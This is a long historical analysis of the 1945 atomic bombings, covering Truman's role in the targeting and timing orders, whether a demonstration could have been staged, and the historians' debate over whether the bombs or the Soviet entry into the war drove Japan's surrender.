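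Szilard also asked the physicist Edward Teller to collect signatures at Los Alamos. Teller later said Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business using their prestige to influence a political decision. A few weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had signed the Scientific Panel's advice on that same decision. Teller did not circulate the petition. He wrote to Szilard that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal, which was also Compton's argument. Teller later regretted this and blamed Oppenheimer's influence, but his letter to Szilard had presented the argument as his own.

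Truman probably never considered the demonstration proposal either. Stimson brought him the Interim Committee's recommendation on 6 June, six days before Franck reached Washington. Byrnes, Truman's representative on the committee, could have told him about the lunchtime conversation of 31 May, but nobody recorded at the time that he did. Kuznick, a historian who holds Truman responsible for authorising the bombings despite the danger of an arms race, says only that the scientists' warnings reached Truman's closest advisers, "if not the President himself".

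### The order of 25 July and the second bomb

Burr explains that the written order exists because the Army Air Forces' commanders sought formal authority from Marshall, who was at Potsdam. They apparently did not want to take responsibility for the first use of atomic weapons on cities. Marshall asked for a draft on 22 July, and three days later Handy signed the order, addressed to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific.

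Most historians have assumed that someone at Potsdam showed Truman the order. In *Q&A*, an interview with Thomas (2026), Wellerstein says he has seen no contemporary evidence of this. He thinks Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have assumed that Truman wanted or needed to see it. Without a record, Truman's approval of the order is an inference. The lack of a record does not prove much, though, because the three men were together at Potsdam and could have talked without anyone taking notes.

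The order authorised further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so the date of the next attack after Hiroshima depended on the weather and on how quickly the crews on Tinian, the island base in the Marianas, could assemble a bomb. They did not have to consult Washington, and nobody had to ask whether Tokyo had had time to understand what had happened or whether the Soviet declaration of war on 8 August had changed the situation.

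Truman may not have known that a second attack was coming so soon. On 24 July Stimson showed him a telegram from Harrison with the dates of the operations, which Truman said was just what he wanted. According to the telegram, the "first one of tested type" would be ready at the Pacific base about 6 August, the second about 24 August, and perhaps three more in September. Wellerstein points out that "tested type" meant only the plutonium bomb. The telegram left out the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time. A reader who did not know that there were two designs would have expected one bomb in early August and no other for more than two weeks. Groves had described both designs on 25 April, and Truman had since read a long account of the plutonium test, so he could have worked out that the telegram covered only one of them, but he may not have done so.

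Bernstein and Sherwin argue that the government could have avoided the attack on Nagasaki if it had kept control of the bombs in Washington and not left delivery to Groves. Maddox replies that a second bomb was necessary so that hardliners in Tokyo could not explain away the first. His argument depends on what Japan's leaders made of the two bombs, which a later section examines. But even if Maddox is right about Tokyo, the officers who sent the second bomb were following a two-week-old order that made the timing depend on the supply of bombs, not acting on a judgement about the hardliners.

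### Kyoto

Truman did take part in one decision about targets, the one about Kyoto. The city had more than a million people and a number of war factories, and it was the Target Committee's first choice. Stimson took it off the list, and Groves kept trying to restore it. In an interview around 1963, Groves said Kyoto ought to put up a statue of Stimson, but he still spoke of Stimson's intervention as interference.

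Why Stimson cared so much is uncertain. In *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*, Wellerstein (2023) rejects the popular explanation that Stimson had spent his honeymoon there. Stimson gave a strategic reason in his diary. Bitterness over the "wanton act" of destroying Kyoto might drive the Japanese towards the Russians after the war. He wrote that when he told Truman again on 24 July why he wanted to spare the city, Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis".

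Truman described the outcome very differently in his journal the next day. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", not at women and children. He also wrote that the United States could not drop it on Kyoto, the old capital, or Tokyo, the new one, and that he and Stimson agreed the target would be "a purely military one". None of the four cities in the order Handy signed that day fits this description. Hiroshima had an important army headquarters, but most of the people in it were civilians.

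### Did Truman think Hiroshima was a military base?

Bernstein and Frank read the entry as a sign that Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself. Wellerstein argues that Truman meant what he wrote. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* summarises his argument that Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated its contrast with Hiroshima. In this account, Truman heard that Kyoto was a civilian target and Hiroshima a military one, and believed he had chosen to spare civilians. Wellerstein told Thomas that he came to this reading because he was studying the decision to spare Kyoto, and that it made more sense to take the entry as an accurate record of what Truman thought he had decided than as an attempt to mislead.

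Other evidence supports the same view. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, a sample announcement given to Truman before the attacks named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base", and Stimson's records of his briefings do not mention telling Truman that civilians would die. Truman's radio address of 9 August called Hiroshima "a military base". An earlier draft, written after the bombing, called it "purely a military base" and said that the United States had not wanted to kill women and children in this first attack. The draft closely resembles the journal entry of 25 July, but several people worked on the address, so the wording may not be Truman's own.

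The conversation of 6 June is harder to reconcile with Wellerstein's argument. Stimson passed on to Truman the advice to bomb a war plant, and said he worried that the air force might leave no undamaged city for the new weapon. Truman laughed and said he understood. If he followed that remark, he should have known that the target would be a city. Wellerstein can answer that seven weeks had passed, that Truman was new to the subject, and that he may have counted a war plant as a military objective. But Truman had heard enough in June that a purely military target should have surprised him in July.

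Burr dates Stimson's briefing on the scale of the destruction to the morning of 8 August, when Truman spoke of the "terrible responsibility" he bore. Truman gave the radio address on the evening of 9 August. The final text no longer included the word "purely", and Truman said that the United States had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible", but he still called Hiroshima a military base and spoke of civilian deaths as yet to come. He may have been sincerely mistaken in July, but he had much less excuse by the time of the address.

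If Wellerstein is right, it mattered more than it seemed that the scientists' papers never reached the president. Szilard's first petition had described atomic bombs as a means of annihilating cities. Truman could have learned from that description what the bomb would do, even if he did not share Szilard's morals. He could have inferred the same from the proposal to demonstrate the bomb on a barren island, which made sense only if the alternative was a place full of people.

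### The halt of 10 August

On 10 August Groves wrote to Marshall that the next plutonium bomb was ahead of schedule and that the air force could drop it in the first suitable weather after 17 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the message that it was not to be dropped on Japan without the president's express authority. That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

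Wellerstein thinks this was when Truman first understood what he had allowed and took control of it. Bernstein has also suggested that the remark shows Truman's belated recognition of mass civilian deaths. Groves later tried to claim credit for the halt, though in August he was doing all he could to get the next bomb ready.

A simpler explanation is that Japan had offered to surrender that same day, and destroying another city while the cabinet was discussing its reply could have ruined the negotiations. Both reasons may have played a part, but only the diplomatic one explains why the halt came on 10 August and not on the 8th or 9th, after Stimson's briefing. Conventional bombing of Japanese cities, which also killed children, continued until the surrender. The Army had not given up on the atomic bomb either, and on 13 August General John Hull, a senior planner, discussed with one of Groves's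 officers whether to keep the next bombs to support the invasion.

Whatever his reasons, Truman stopped the bombing with a single instruction, and he could have given the same instruction in July. This is the best reply to the argument that he was powerless because a plan was already in motion. Norris's wording allows for this, because only someone with the authority to override a plan can decline to override it.

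### How reviewers have received the argument

Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's account of Hiroshima. Ross, a history doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, calls it the book's most original and provocative argument. His criticisms concern other parts of the book. He thinks the book moves too quickly through the years from 1945 to 1950, and he wanted Wellerstein to trace Truman's influence through later administrations before claiming that this influence still shapes nuclear policy.

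In *The Burden of the Bomb*, the former CIA official John Lauder finds the case about Kyoto strong but faults Wellerstein for leaving out an essay on the hydrogen bomb by the political scientist Warner Schilling. The essay, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing", argued that presidents tend to make the smallest decision they can to keep their options open. Lauder considers Truman's assent to the target list a prime example. The comparison is only partly apt, because a minimal decision in July 1945 let the bombings go ahead and did not keep Truman's options open.

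The book also won the 2026 Harry S. Truman Book Award, and the Truman Library Institute's *2026 Truman Book Award Winner Revisits Truman and the Bomb* (2026) notes that Wellerstein read documents historians had often cited in a different way. The institute promotes Truman's legacy, and the book portrays him as a humane man who came to detest the weapon, so the prize is weak evidence for its thesis. Wellerstein's page of reviews for *The Most Awful Responsibility* quotes the strategist Lawrence Freedman calling the book "meticulous and enthralling", but an author's selection of extracts is bound to be favourable. Kuznick portrays Truman much less sympathetically, as a man who always insisted that he felt no remorse and boasted that he "never lost any sleep over that decision".

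## Whether a demonstration could have been staged in time

If Truman could halt the atomic bombing with one instruction in August, he could also have ordered a demonstration in July, provided the Manhattan Project was able to stage one. The people who discussed the idea at lunch on 31 May doubted that it was. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* lists their worries. The bomb could turn out to be a dud, Japan could shoot down the aircraft or move captured Americans to the site, and a later attack could come as less of a shock. Most of these objections apply only to certain kinds of demonstration, and the fear of a dud was much more reasonable before the Trinity test of 16 July than after it.

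### The objections of 31 May

The practical objections may not have decided the matter. The earliest evidence of what people said is in the August letters between Lawrence and his friend Darrow, and *Did Lawrence doubt the bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) quotes both men at length. Lawrence recalled making the proposal briefly in the morning session, after which Byrnes asked him more about it over lunch. According to Darrow, Stimson rejected it because the bomb would kill no more people, in order of magnitude, than the fire raids already had, and because a harmless demonstration would have no effect on the Japanese. Lawrence replied that Darrow had the facts "essentially straight", apart from the length of the discussion. In these passages neither man mentions duds, prisoners or aircraft, which is weak evidence that the practical objections mattered less at the time than in later accounts.

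The fear of a dud was reasonable in May, because nobody had yet set off an atomic bomb of either type. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, which he had taken to the White House in April, Groves expected one gun-type bomb about 1 August and a second only by the end of the year. Implosion bombs would follow from late August, but he thought each would have the force of only 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. Anyone planning a demonstration then had to choose between the one bomb its designers trusted and a design that might perform poorly in front of observers.

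The Trinity test removed most of this difficulty. On 30 July Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, put the energy of the test at 21,000 to 24,000 tons of TNT. He still saw a risk that later plutonium bombs would go off too early and lose force, because faster production at the Hanford reactors created more of an unwanted isotope. But he expected even such a bomb to explode with a force "on the order of thousands of tons", which no witness would have taken for a dud. The gun-type bomb remained untested, but the Army was willing to drop it on Hiroshima anyway, where a failure would have left the uranium in Japanese hands. In a demonstration over Tokyo Bay, a bomb that failed would have sunk.

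A failure would also have embarrassed the United States only if it had told someone to watch, and the objection about the aircraft likewise applies only to an announced demonstration. A bomb set off on a tower in the desert would not have needed an aircraft. Over Japan, an unannounced demonstration flight could have looked much like the flight to Hiroshima. Under the *Plan of Operations* that Groves (1945) drew up on 24 July, a B-29 would drop the bomb from at least 30,000 feet, with two more B-29s carrying instruments and no other friendly aircraft nearby. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the air force's official history, says the crews delivered the bomb "pretty much as hundreds of thousands of other bombs had been delivered". Tokyo was probably better defended than Hiroshima, but American bombers had been reaching it for months.

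Groves later made a better version of this argument in a television interview, transcribed in Groves and Freed (1963). He said that after a demonstration or a warning, the Japanese would have made every effort to shoot down the next aircraft carrying a bomb, and that it probably would not have reached its target. But the attack on Hiroshima gave Japan much the same notice, and the crew that bombed Nagasaki three days later survived, even after abandoning an attempt to bomb Kokura. A pause of two weeks would have given the Japanese longer to prepare, so the risk would have been somewhat higher than it was on 9 August.

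The objection that the Japanese might have moved prisoners into the area is the narrowest, because it applies only if the United States had named a place in Japan in advance. It counts against Marshall's proposal to warn the people of named manufacturing areas and against the Franck committee's ultimatum, but not against a test in America or an unannounced explosion over Japan.

### Observers at a test site

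Under both the Franck committee's proposal and the third option in the Chicago poll, the government would choose the witnesses and could make sure they were watching.

Trinity gives a fair idea of what observers at a demonstration would have seen. In a report to Stimson of 18 July, later published by the State Department, Groves wrote that for a moment the light within 20 miles equalled several suns at midday, and that the ball of fire lasted several seconds. His deputy, General Thomas Farrell, was in a control shelter 10,000 yards from the explosion with about twenty other people. By eleven on the morning of the test, news stories were coming in from all over New Mexico, including one about a blind woman who had seen the light. To keep people from learning what the explosion was, Groves had the air base issue a news release, and with the help of the Office of Censorship he limited coverage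 to that release and some brief eyewitness stories.

Afterwards the observers could have inspected the ground. Groves thought tanks could have driven through the area within thirty minutes. The organisers could have put up buildings to meet Oppenheimer's complaint that a desert has little in it to destroy. The main danger was to people's eyes. Groves expected permanent damage to the sight of anyone who looked directly at the explosion from half a mile away, temporary blindness at one mile, and some temporary impairment even beyond ten. The observers at Trinity looked through welder's glass, and guests at a demonstration could have done the same. An explosion near the ground would also have left radioactive material behind, which was a good reason to prefer an island with nobody downwind.

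The difficulty was getting the right observers to a demonstration. Delegates from the Allied countries were in San Francisco in June, but their conference ended on 26 June, almost three weeks before the first bomb was tested. Japanese observers would have been even harder to bring. Konoye's mission to Moscow never took place, even though the Soviet Union was neutral, and a Japanese delegation to a test would have had to travel to enemy territory.

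Groves told Freed that a demonstration would have taken "months of effort". His reasons were mostly political. He said there would have been a terrific argument at home, the project would have become public, and scientists would have asked why the bomb was not more powerful. Wellerstein warns that Groves's recollections in this interview are self-justifying and need a good deal of scepticism. Still, "months" may not be much of an exaggeration for a test before invited foreigners, though it is a poor estimate for a bomb dropped near Tokyo, which would have needed only the crew and equipment already on Tinian.

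The Trinity test could have served as the demonstration without using an extra bomb. But the United States would have had to invite observers in June, when the Target Committee's estimates of the plutonium bomb's yield went as low as 700 tons of TNT and nobody knew whether it would work at all. Fear of a dud was close to a decisive argument against a demonstration only for this design.

### A night burst over Tokyo Bay

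Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, examine two possible demonstrations in Japan that they think the Scientific Panel probably discussed and rejected. In one, an aircraft would set off a bomb at night over the middle of Tokyo Bay.

The bay is about 15 kilometres across, so the nearest shore would have been roughly 7.5 kilometres from the explosion. Von Hippel and Yoshida conclude that there would have been no damage on land. Groves's figures support this for buildings, though not necessarily for windows. He expected serious damage over six or seven square miles, or within a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so the crew could have missed the centre by some five kilometres without wrecking a waterfront district. Anyone on the water close to the explosion would have been in danger. Von Hippel and Yoshida mention fishing vessels and coastal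 ships, and Groves thought that gamma rays might kill unshielded people up to 3,500 feet away.

The bigger weakness is that by morning the demonstration would have left no lasting evidence of what the bomb could destroy. Only a few officials would have happened to see the flash. According to von Hippel and Yoshida, the light from a 20-kiloton fireball peaks about 1.5 seconds after detonation and falls to about a tenth of its peak at about 8 seconds. The light might fade even faster than that. Groves, drawing on the Trinity test, wrote that at ten miles it would be as bright as a thousand suns for a few thousandths of a second, but only one or two suns by the end of the first second. If he was right, most people could not have turned to look before the brightest part ended.

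Von Hippel and Yoshida warn that the fireball from a demonstration could have blinded people looking straight at it. By Groves's estimates, people on the shore would have suffered only temporary eye damage, but he made them before anyone had exploded a bomb near a city, and eyes adapted to the dark would have been more vulnerable.

The United States could have drawn more of the important witnesses by telling the Japanese government when to watch. But this would also have warned anti-aircraft gunners and made any failure public. The objections raised on 31 May are strongest against an announced explosion over Japan. They largely don't apply to an unannounced one, but many of the important witnesses would have missed it.

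### A burst over forest near Tokyo

Von Hippel and Yoshida's other design, an explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo, would have left better evidence. People in the capital could have seen the flash, and the explosion would have felled and burned trees over an area about 3 kilometres across. They compare this with the forest in Siberia that an exploding space rock flattened in 1908, where a Soviet expedition photographed the fallen trees in 1927.

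An official who missed the flash could have driven out to see the damage, and scientists could have estimated the force of the blast from how far the damage reached. The crew could also have flown by day, as they had trained to do. Von Hippel and Yoshida describe the target area as uninhabited, but some forestry workers or villagers might have been within range, and fire could have spread. Even so, the demonstration would probably have killed far fewer people than an attack on any city.

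The Japanese army would have controlled the site and could have kept others out or offered its own explanation of what had happened. It had the same control at Hiroshima. Its leaders received accurate reports from there and, according to von Hippel and Yoshida, played down the threat in what they told the cabinet. Burned trees might not have persuaded anyone in Tokyo, but of the three designs this one best fits conditions in early August, because it needed no invited observers and would have left physical evidence to inspect.

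### The supply of bombs

Stimson wrote in 1947 that the United States had "no bombs to waste". Groves's forecasts from late July make it possible to check this.

| Bombs | Forecast in late July | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium gun-type bomb | 1–10 August | Ready 31 July, dropped 6 August |
| First plutonium implosion bomb | About 6 August | Dropped 9 August |
| Second plutonium implosion bomb | 24 August | Moved up to 17 or 18 August; not used |
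| September | Three or four | |
| October | Three or four | |
| November | At least five | |
| December | Seven | |

Groves (1945) told Marshall on 10 August that the project had gained four days in manufacture, which moved the third bomb's date forward. He expected to ship the final components from New Mexico on 12 or 13 August. The new date remained a forecast because Truman halted the atomic bombing on 10 August. According to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*, Groves recommended delaying the shipment to give the Japanese government time.

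If the United States had used the uranium bomb for a demonstration on 6 August, it could still have attacked a city with the plutonium bomb on 9 August, three days after the actual first attack. A second attack would have had to wait for the third bomb until 17 or 18 August, eight or nine days after the actual attack on Nagasaki. Officials making the choice in July expected that bomb on 24 August, so they would have calculated a delay of fifteen days for the second attack. Demonstrating the plutonium bomb instead would have given almost the same result.

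Three days was very little time for Tokyo to answer. If the United States had waited until 18 August, it would again have had two bombs, as it had at the start of the month, with 75 days left before the planned landing on Kyushu on 1 November. If it had waited until 24 August, the later forecast date, 69 days would have been left. Groves's figures imply nine to eleven bombs by the end of October, so a demonstration would have used roughly a tenth of them. Bad weather could have added several days, since a demonstration needed a clear sky and the Hiroshima bombing was delayed six days for lack of one.

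Stimson's phrase was therefore fair for one or two weeks in August, but not for the time left before the invasion. It was also fair on 31 May, when only one trusted bomb was forecast for the rest of the year. Nobody seems to have reconsidered the question after the Trinity test changed the figures.

There were reasons to hurry besides the invasion. People were dying in the war every day, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. Waiting until the 18th would have left Soviet troops fighting for more than a week before the next bomb, so anyone in Washington who hoped to limit their advance had reason to oppose the delay.

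### Taking Little Boy apart

The United States could also have made more bombs from the same supply of fissile material. Implosion compresses the metal, so an implosion bomb needs less of it than a gun-type bomb does. On 19 July, three days after Trinity, Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that the project could use the uranium from Little Boy in several implosion bombs with composite cores of uranium-235 and plutonium. The country would have had one bomb fewer in early August but several more after a delay of perhaps a few weeks. It could then have demonstrated the plutonium bomb and still had a stockpile to back up its threat, although it would have had no atomic bomb to attack with in the meantime.

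Groves kept to the existing plan, although on 24 July he had called the composite design "thoroughly sound" and was relying on it to reach seven bombs in December. Six days later he was more careful and mentioned the difficulties that new designs always bring. He told Marshall that switching production to composite cores would cause a ten-day delay at first, which the project would make up in about a month. If Marshall decided before 1 August, there would probably be no delay. Groves advised him to wait until they knew what the present bomb had done.

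## What moved Japan's leaders to surrender

The United States could probably have staged some kind of demonstration by early August. Whether it would have ended the war is harder to judge. The best evidence is how Japan's leaders reacted to the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that evidence is patchy. In *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters that followed his 2006 review of Hasegawa's book, the Japanese historian Sadao Asada points out that Japan's government systematically destroyed its records in the weeks before the American occupation began. Historians have to rely on a few diaries, on memoirs and on what Japanese leaders told American interrogators after the war.

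On 6 August Japan's leaders still had two plans for avoiding unconditional surrender. One was the approach to Moscow. The other was Ketsu Go, or "Operation Decisive", in which the army and navy would make the American landing so costly that Washington would agree to negotiate. Frank (2023), in *What Were the Japanese Thinking?*, estimates that Japan had 700,000 to 900,000 men on Kyushu by mid-1945 and had saved 10,000 aircraft for the battle, about half of them for suicide attacks. He stresses that the military saw no point in settling peace terms before the battle had given Japan something to bargain with. Ward Wilson argues in *The Winning Weapon?* that both plans could still have succeeded after Hiroshima, but neither was possible once the Soviet Union invaded.

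### From Hiroshima to the Soviet attack

Tokyo learned the scale of the destruction on the morning of 7 August, when an army message reported that a single bomb had destroyed all of Hiroshima in an instant. Government monitors picked up Truman's announcement that the bomb was atomic, but the army's leaders refused to accept this without an investigation. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, argued that the United States could have enough material for only a few such bombs, and that world opinion might stop it from using them. Frank traces these responses to Japan's own atomic project, which had produced no bomb but from which the leadership had learned how slow and expensive it was to make the material for one.

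Historians disagree about what Togo told the cabinet that afternoon. According to a Foreign Ministry compilation that Burr includes, he said that the bomb gave Japan an occasion to surrender on the Potsdam terms. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, traces the claim to the post-war testimony of Hisatsune Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary. Togo wrote only that the army had played down the bomb and wanted to wait for its investigators. When an interviewer asked him about the alleged proposal, he said he had reported the American threat to bomb other places. Asada replies that the compilation's editor, the Foreign Ministry's archivist, presumably had access to Togo. The cabinet did not act on any such proposal, but decided to send a team to Hiroshima and to protest through the Red Cross and the Swiss that the bomb violated international law.

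The cable Togo sent Sato that day, after the cabinet meeting, is better evidence than either man's recollections. Togo wrote that the situation was "becoming more and more pressing" and told Sato to get Moscow's answer at once. He may have wanted to accept the Potsdam terms by then, but he was still trying the Soviet route first.

On 8 August Togo saw the emperor in a new palace shelter that officials thought would better withstand an atomic bomb. By Togo's account, Hirohito said that the new weapon had made it "less and less possible to continue the war". He did not want to miss the chance of "bargaining for more favorable conditions now", but he doubted that the leaders could ever agree on the terms they wanted. So he asked Togo to end the war as soon as possible.

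Asada's English quotation of Hirohito's remark on 8 August adds in brackets that the bargaining would be "with the Allied powers", which turns the remark into a decision to deal with Washington. Hasegawa objects that Japan was then bargaining only with Moscow. He is right about the added words, but he also records in a note that Togo later told an interviewer he had suggested to the emperor that day that Japan accept the Potsdam terms. Togo became evasive when asked whether he and the emperor had settled on this before the Soviet attack. Hirohito clearly wanted to end the war quickly on 8 August, but nothing written at the time shows whether he meant to do so through Moscow or by accepting the Potsdam terms directly.

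Togo and Prime Minister Suzuki agreed to call the Supreme War Council, but it did not meet until the next morning because some of its military members had other commitments. Hasegawa takes the delay as a sign that Hiroshima had not shocked them very much, and Asada calls it "criminal". The delay could equally have been a tactic, since Frank writes that the army was fending Togo off.

Sato saw Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, in Moscow that evening, expecting to hear whether the Soviet Union would receive Prince Konoye as the emperor's envoy. Molotov instead gave him a declaration of war. Sato's telegram reporting it never left Moscow. The government in Tokyo first heard of the invasion of Manchuria, the Japanese-controlled territory in north-east China, when a news agency telephoned at about four in the morning on 9 August. Togo repeatedly asked the caller if he was sure. Sakomizu later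 wrote that he felt as if the ground were collapsing under him.

### The deadlock and the emperor's decision

The Supreme War Council met that morning and split evenly. Suzuki, Togo and Admiral Mitsumasa Yonai, the navy minister, were willing to accept the Potsdam Declaration if the imperial house survived. Anami, Toyoda and General Yoshijiro Umezu, the army's chief of staff, wanted three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, it would try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country. News of the bombing of Nagasaki arrived during the argument, but nobody changed sides. The full cabinet could not agree either.

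Under the usual rules, a deadlock meant the war went on. The officials who wanted peace used it as a reason to bring the question to Hirohito, who normally approved what his ministers had settled. Konoye arranged for Mamoru Shigemitsu, a former foreign minister, to see Marquis Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser, that afternoon, and Kido persuaded Hirohito to accept the plan. Around midnight the leaders gathered in the palace shelter and each gave his opinion. Anami hinted at civil war. Umezu called the Soviet attack "unfavorable" but said it did not rule out Ketsu Go. Hirohito chose to accept the surrender terms with the single condition.

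Baron Kiichiro Hiranuma, an extreme nationalist, had by then rewritten that condition. Togo had wanted to protect the emperor and his household, and a constitutional monarchy could have done that. Japan's 10 August offer instead excluded any demand that "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank, following Herbert Bix, reads this as a claim that the emperor would stand above the occupation authorities and could veto their reforms. Byrnes replied that the emperor's authority would be "subject to" the Allied commander and that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government.

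Japan's leaders quarrelled again over the reply. Umezu and Toyoda told the emperor that accepting it would make Japan little better than a "slave nation", and he rebuked them for judging too hastily. The cabinet was still divided on 13 August, when Anami asked for more time. Suzuki refused, saying that if Japan missed this chance, the Soviet Union would take Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, as well as Manchuria and Korea. He said Japan had to end the war while it could still deal with the United States. On the morning of 14 August, Hirohito called the leaders to the shelter again and told them to accept.

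That night a group of army officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording of the emperor's announcement. They needed the support of Anami, who seemed to waver but would not join them, and who killed himself early the next day. Frank thinks the plot had no real chance of success and that the greater danger came from the commanders in China and South-East Asia, who told Tokyo they would not comply. They led between a quarter and a third of all Japanese under arms, and they gave way only after the emperor sent personal representatives. Any account of the surrender therefore has to explain why the soldiers obeyed as well as why Hirohito decided to surrender.

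### Two audiences, two explanations

Hirohito explained the surrender twice in three days and gave different reasons each time. According to the National Archives of Japan's *The Imperial rescript ending the War*, he issued the first rescript, or formal proclamation, on 14 August, and the radio broadcast followed at noon the next day. In the English text, Hirohito (1945), *Imperial Rescript on the Termination of the War*, he told his subjects that the war had developed "not necessarily to Japan's advantage" and that the enemy had begun to use "a new and most cruel bomb". He said that fighting on could lead to the end of the Japanese nation and even of human civilisation. He did not mention the Soviet attack, unless the phrase "the general trends of the world" refers to it.

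On 17 August, Emperor Hirohito told the armed forces that fighting on would endanger the foundation of the empire "now that the Soviet Union has entered the war against us", and he did not mention the atomic bomb.

Frank has cited the first rescript as evidence that the bomb mattered more, and Hasegawa cites the second in reply. Neither text is good evidence of motive, because the government wrote both to persuade people to accept defeat. It told civilians, who had lived under air attack for months, about a bomb they had no defence against, and it told officers who might still have wanted to fight on about a second enemy, the Soviet Union. Suzuki gave both reasons in his own broadcast on 15 August. Hasegawa claims that this invalidates Frank's ranking of the two, but it doesn't support Hasegawa's own ranking either.

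### The bomb, the invasion and the throne

Asada's case rests on the shock of the bomb, which struck the homeland without warning. The Soviet attack fell on an army overseas, and Japanese intelligence had watched the Soviets prepare for it. Anami, Umezu and Torashiro Kawabe, the army's deputy chief of staff, all wanted to fight on after the Soviet attack, so Asada concludes that it did not convince the military of the need to surrender. In his account, the generals accepted surrender because of the emperor's decision, and "what moved the emperor was the shock of the atomic bomb".

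The first half of this is well supported, but the second depends heavily on Kido. He later recalled Hirohito saying on 7 August that the war must end regardless of his own safety, but Kido's diary for that day says only that the emperor gave his view and asked questions. Hasegawa points out that Kido worked hard after the war to present Hirohito as the man who had saved his people, and that a week before Hiroshima the emperor was chiefly worried about the safety of the sacred imperial regalia. Kido also once said that the bomb alone could have brought peace, but in 1967 he said that the bomb and the Soviet entry into the war had both been crucial.

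Hasegawa argues that Soviet entry mattered more because it destroyed the policy Togo was still following on 7 August. It also changed which enemy Japan's leaders feared most. They had hoped the Soviets would help them against American demands, but now they expected the Americans to treat the throne better than the communists would. On 9 August Shigemitsu urged this danger on Kido, shortly before Kido went to the emperor. Suzuki's warning about Hokkaido four days later is consistent with this fear.

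Asada's point that the army expected the Soviet attack is weaker than it seems. At the end of July an intelligence officer warned that it might come as early as 10 August, but the colonel in charge of war planning replied that Stalin was "not so stupid" as to attack so soon, and his superiors agreed. As late as 8 August the army's planners hoped to keep the Soviet Union neutral, or even to bring it into the war on Japan's side. Kawabe's diary shows that the attack shocked him more than the bombing of Hiroshima did, but made him no more willing to surrender. On the 7th he was "seriously disturbed" by the reports from Hiroshima. On the 9th he began his entry with "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that his judgement had been wrong. But he added that Japan had no choice except to keep fighting, and by evening he was planning a military dictatorship.

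The same difficulty affects several of Hasegawa's other witnesses. Toyoda told American interrogators that the Soviet attack had done more than the bombs to hasten the surrender, and that it had been time to accept the Potsdam terms. But in August 1945 he had voted for three further conditions on the day of the attack, and had then urged the emperor to reject Byrnes's reply. The testimony of Suzuki, Frank's main witness, has a similar problem. He said in December 1945 that after the atomic bomb the Supreme War Council no longer expected an American landing and decided to seek peace, but half of its members had made no such decision.

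Hasegawa concedes that it is hard to document how Soviet entry affected Hirohito himself. He attributes the leaders' silence about it in later discussions to denial, because they were ashamed of having trusted Moscow. That may be true, but the argument is risky because it lets him treat both a mention of Soviet entry and the lack of one as evidence for his view. *The Winning Weapon?* and Hasegawa's work have nonetheless shifted opinion. In *Why Japan Surrendered*, Richard Rhodes, who wrote the best-known history of the bomb, says Hasegawa persuaded him that the two bombings did not drive the decision. Hasegawa (2019) has since repeated that they had no immediate and direct effect on it.

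Frank judges Soviet entry "significant but not decisive" and gives most weight to what Hirohito said and when. Hirohito told Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet attack, that the war must end. In Frank's account, the emperor gave three reasons at the midnight conference: his loss of faith in Ketsu Go, the conventional and atomic bombing, and the "domestic situation". The bomb also undermined Ketsu Go, because an enemy who could destroy cities one at a time had no need to invade. This argument explains Suzuki's position better than that of the army, which told parliament in September that atomic bombs would be very hard to use against troops fighting at close quarters.

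The record of the midnight conference is also less reliable than Frank suggests. According to Hasegawa, the emperor's reference to the atomic bomb appears only in the journal of Masahiko Takeshita, Anami's brother-in-law, who was not in the room. No one who was there remembered it. Frank is more convincing when he says that the first reports from Manchuria badly understated the Soviet advance, but Japan lost Moscow as a mediator however far Soviet forces had advanced. Frank also writes that the Soviet Union lacked the ships to carry a huge army to Japan. But in an earlier book, which Hasegawa quotes, Frank judged the shipping "limited but sufficient" to land three divisions on Hokkaido in stages, with a very good chance of success. So the north was exposed, even though Umezu may have been right that the plan for Kyushu survived.

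According to Burr's summary, Bix suggests that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war together made Hirohito and his court fear that the imperial house would not survive if the fighting continued. In Bix's view, the emperor acted mainly to stay on the throne and preserve its political power. The threat could also come from inside Japan. On 12 August Yonai told Admiral Takagi that the bombs and the Soviet attack were in a way a godsend, because Japan could now stop fighting without admitting that the real reason was the situation at home. He said he had wanted peace mainly because he feared that situation.

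This remark, made in private during the crisis, is among the most useful evidence on any side. Frank now gives it much more weight than it usually gets in the debate over whether the bomb or the Soviet Union brought about the surrender, and he endorses the historian Noriko Kawamura's argument that the domestic situation was the central factor in Hirohito's decision. Officials had warned in June of local famines by the autumn, workers were leaving the factories to look for food, and people could see that the armed forces could not protect them. Hasegawa also thinks that Hirohito cared above all about preserving the imperial house. Bix, Frank and Hasegawa therefore broadly agree on what the emperor was trying to save, but differ over what convinced him that he had to act in the second week of August.

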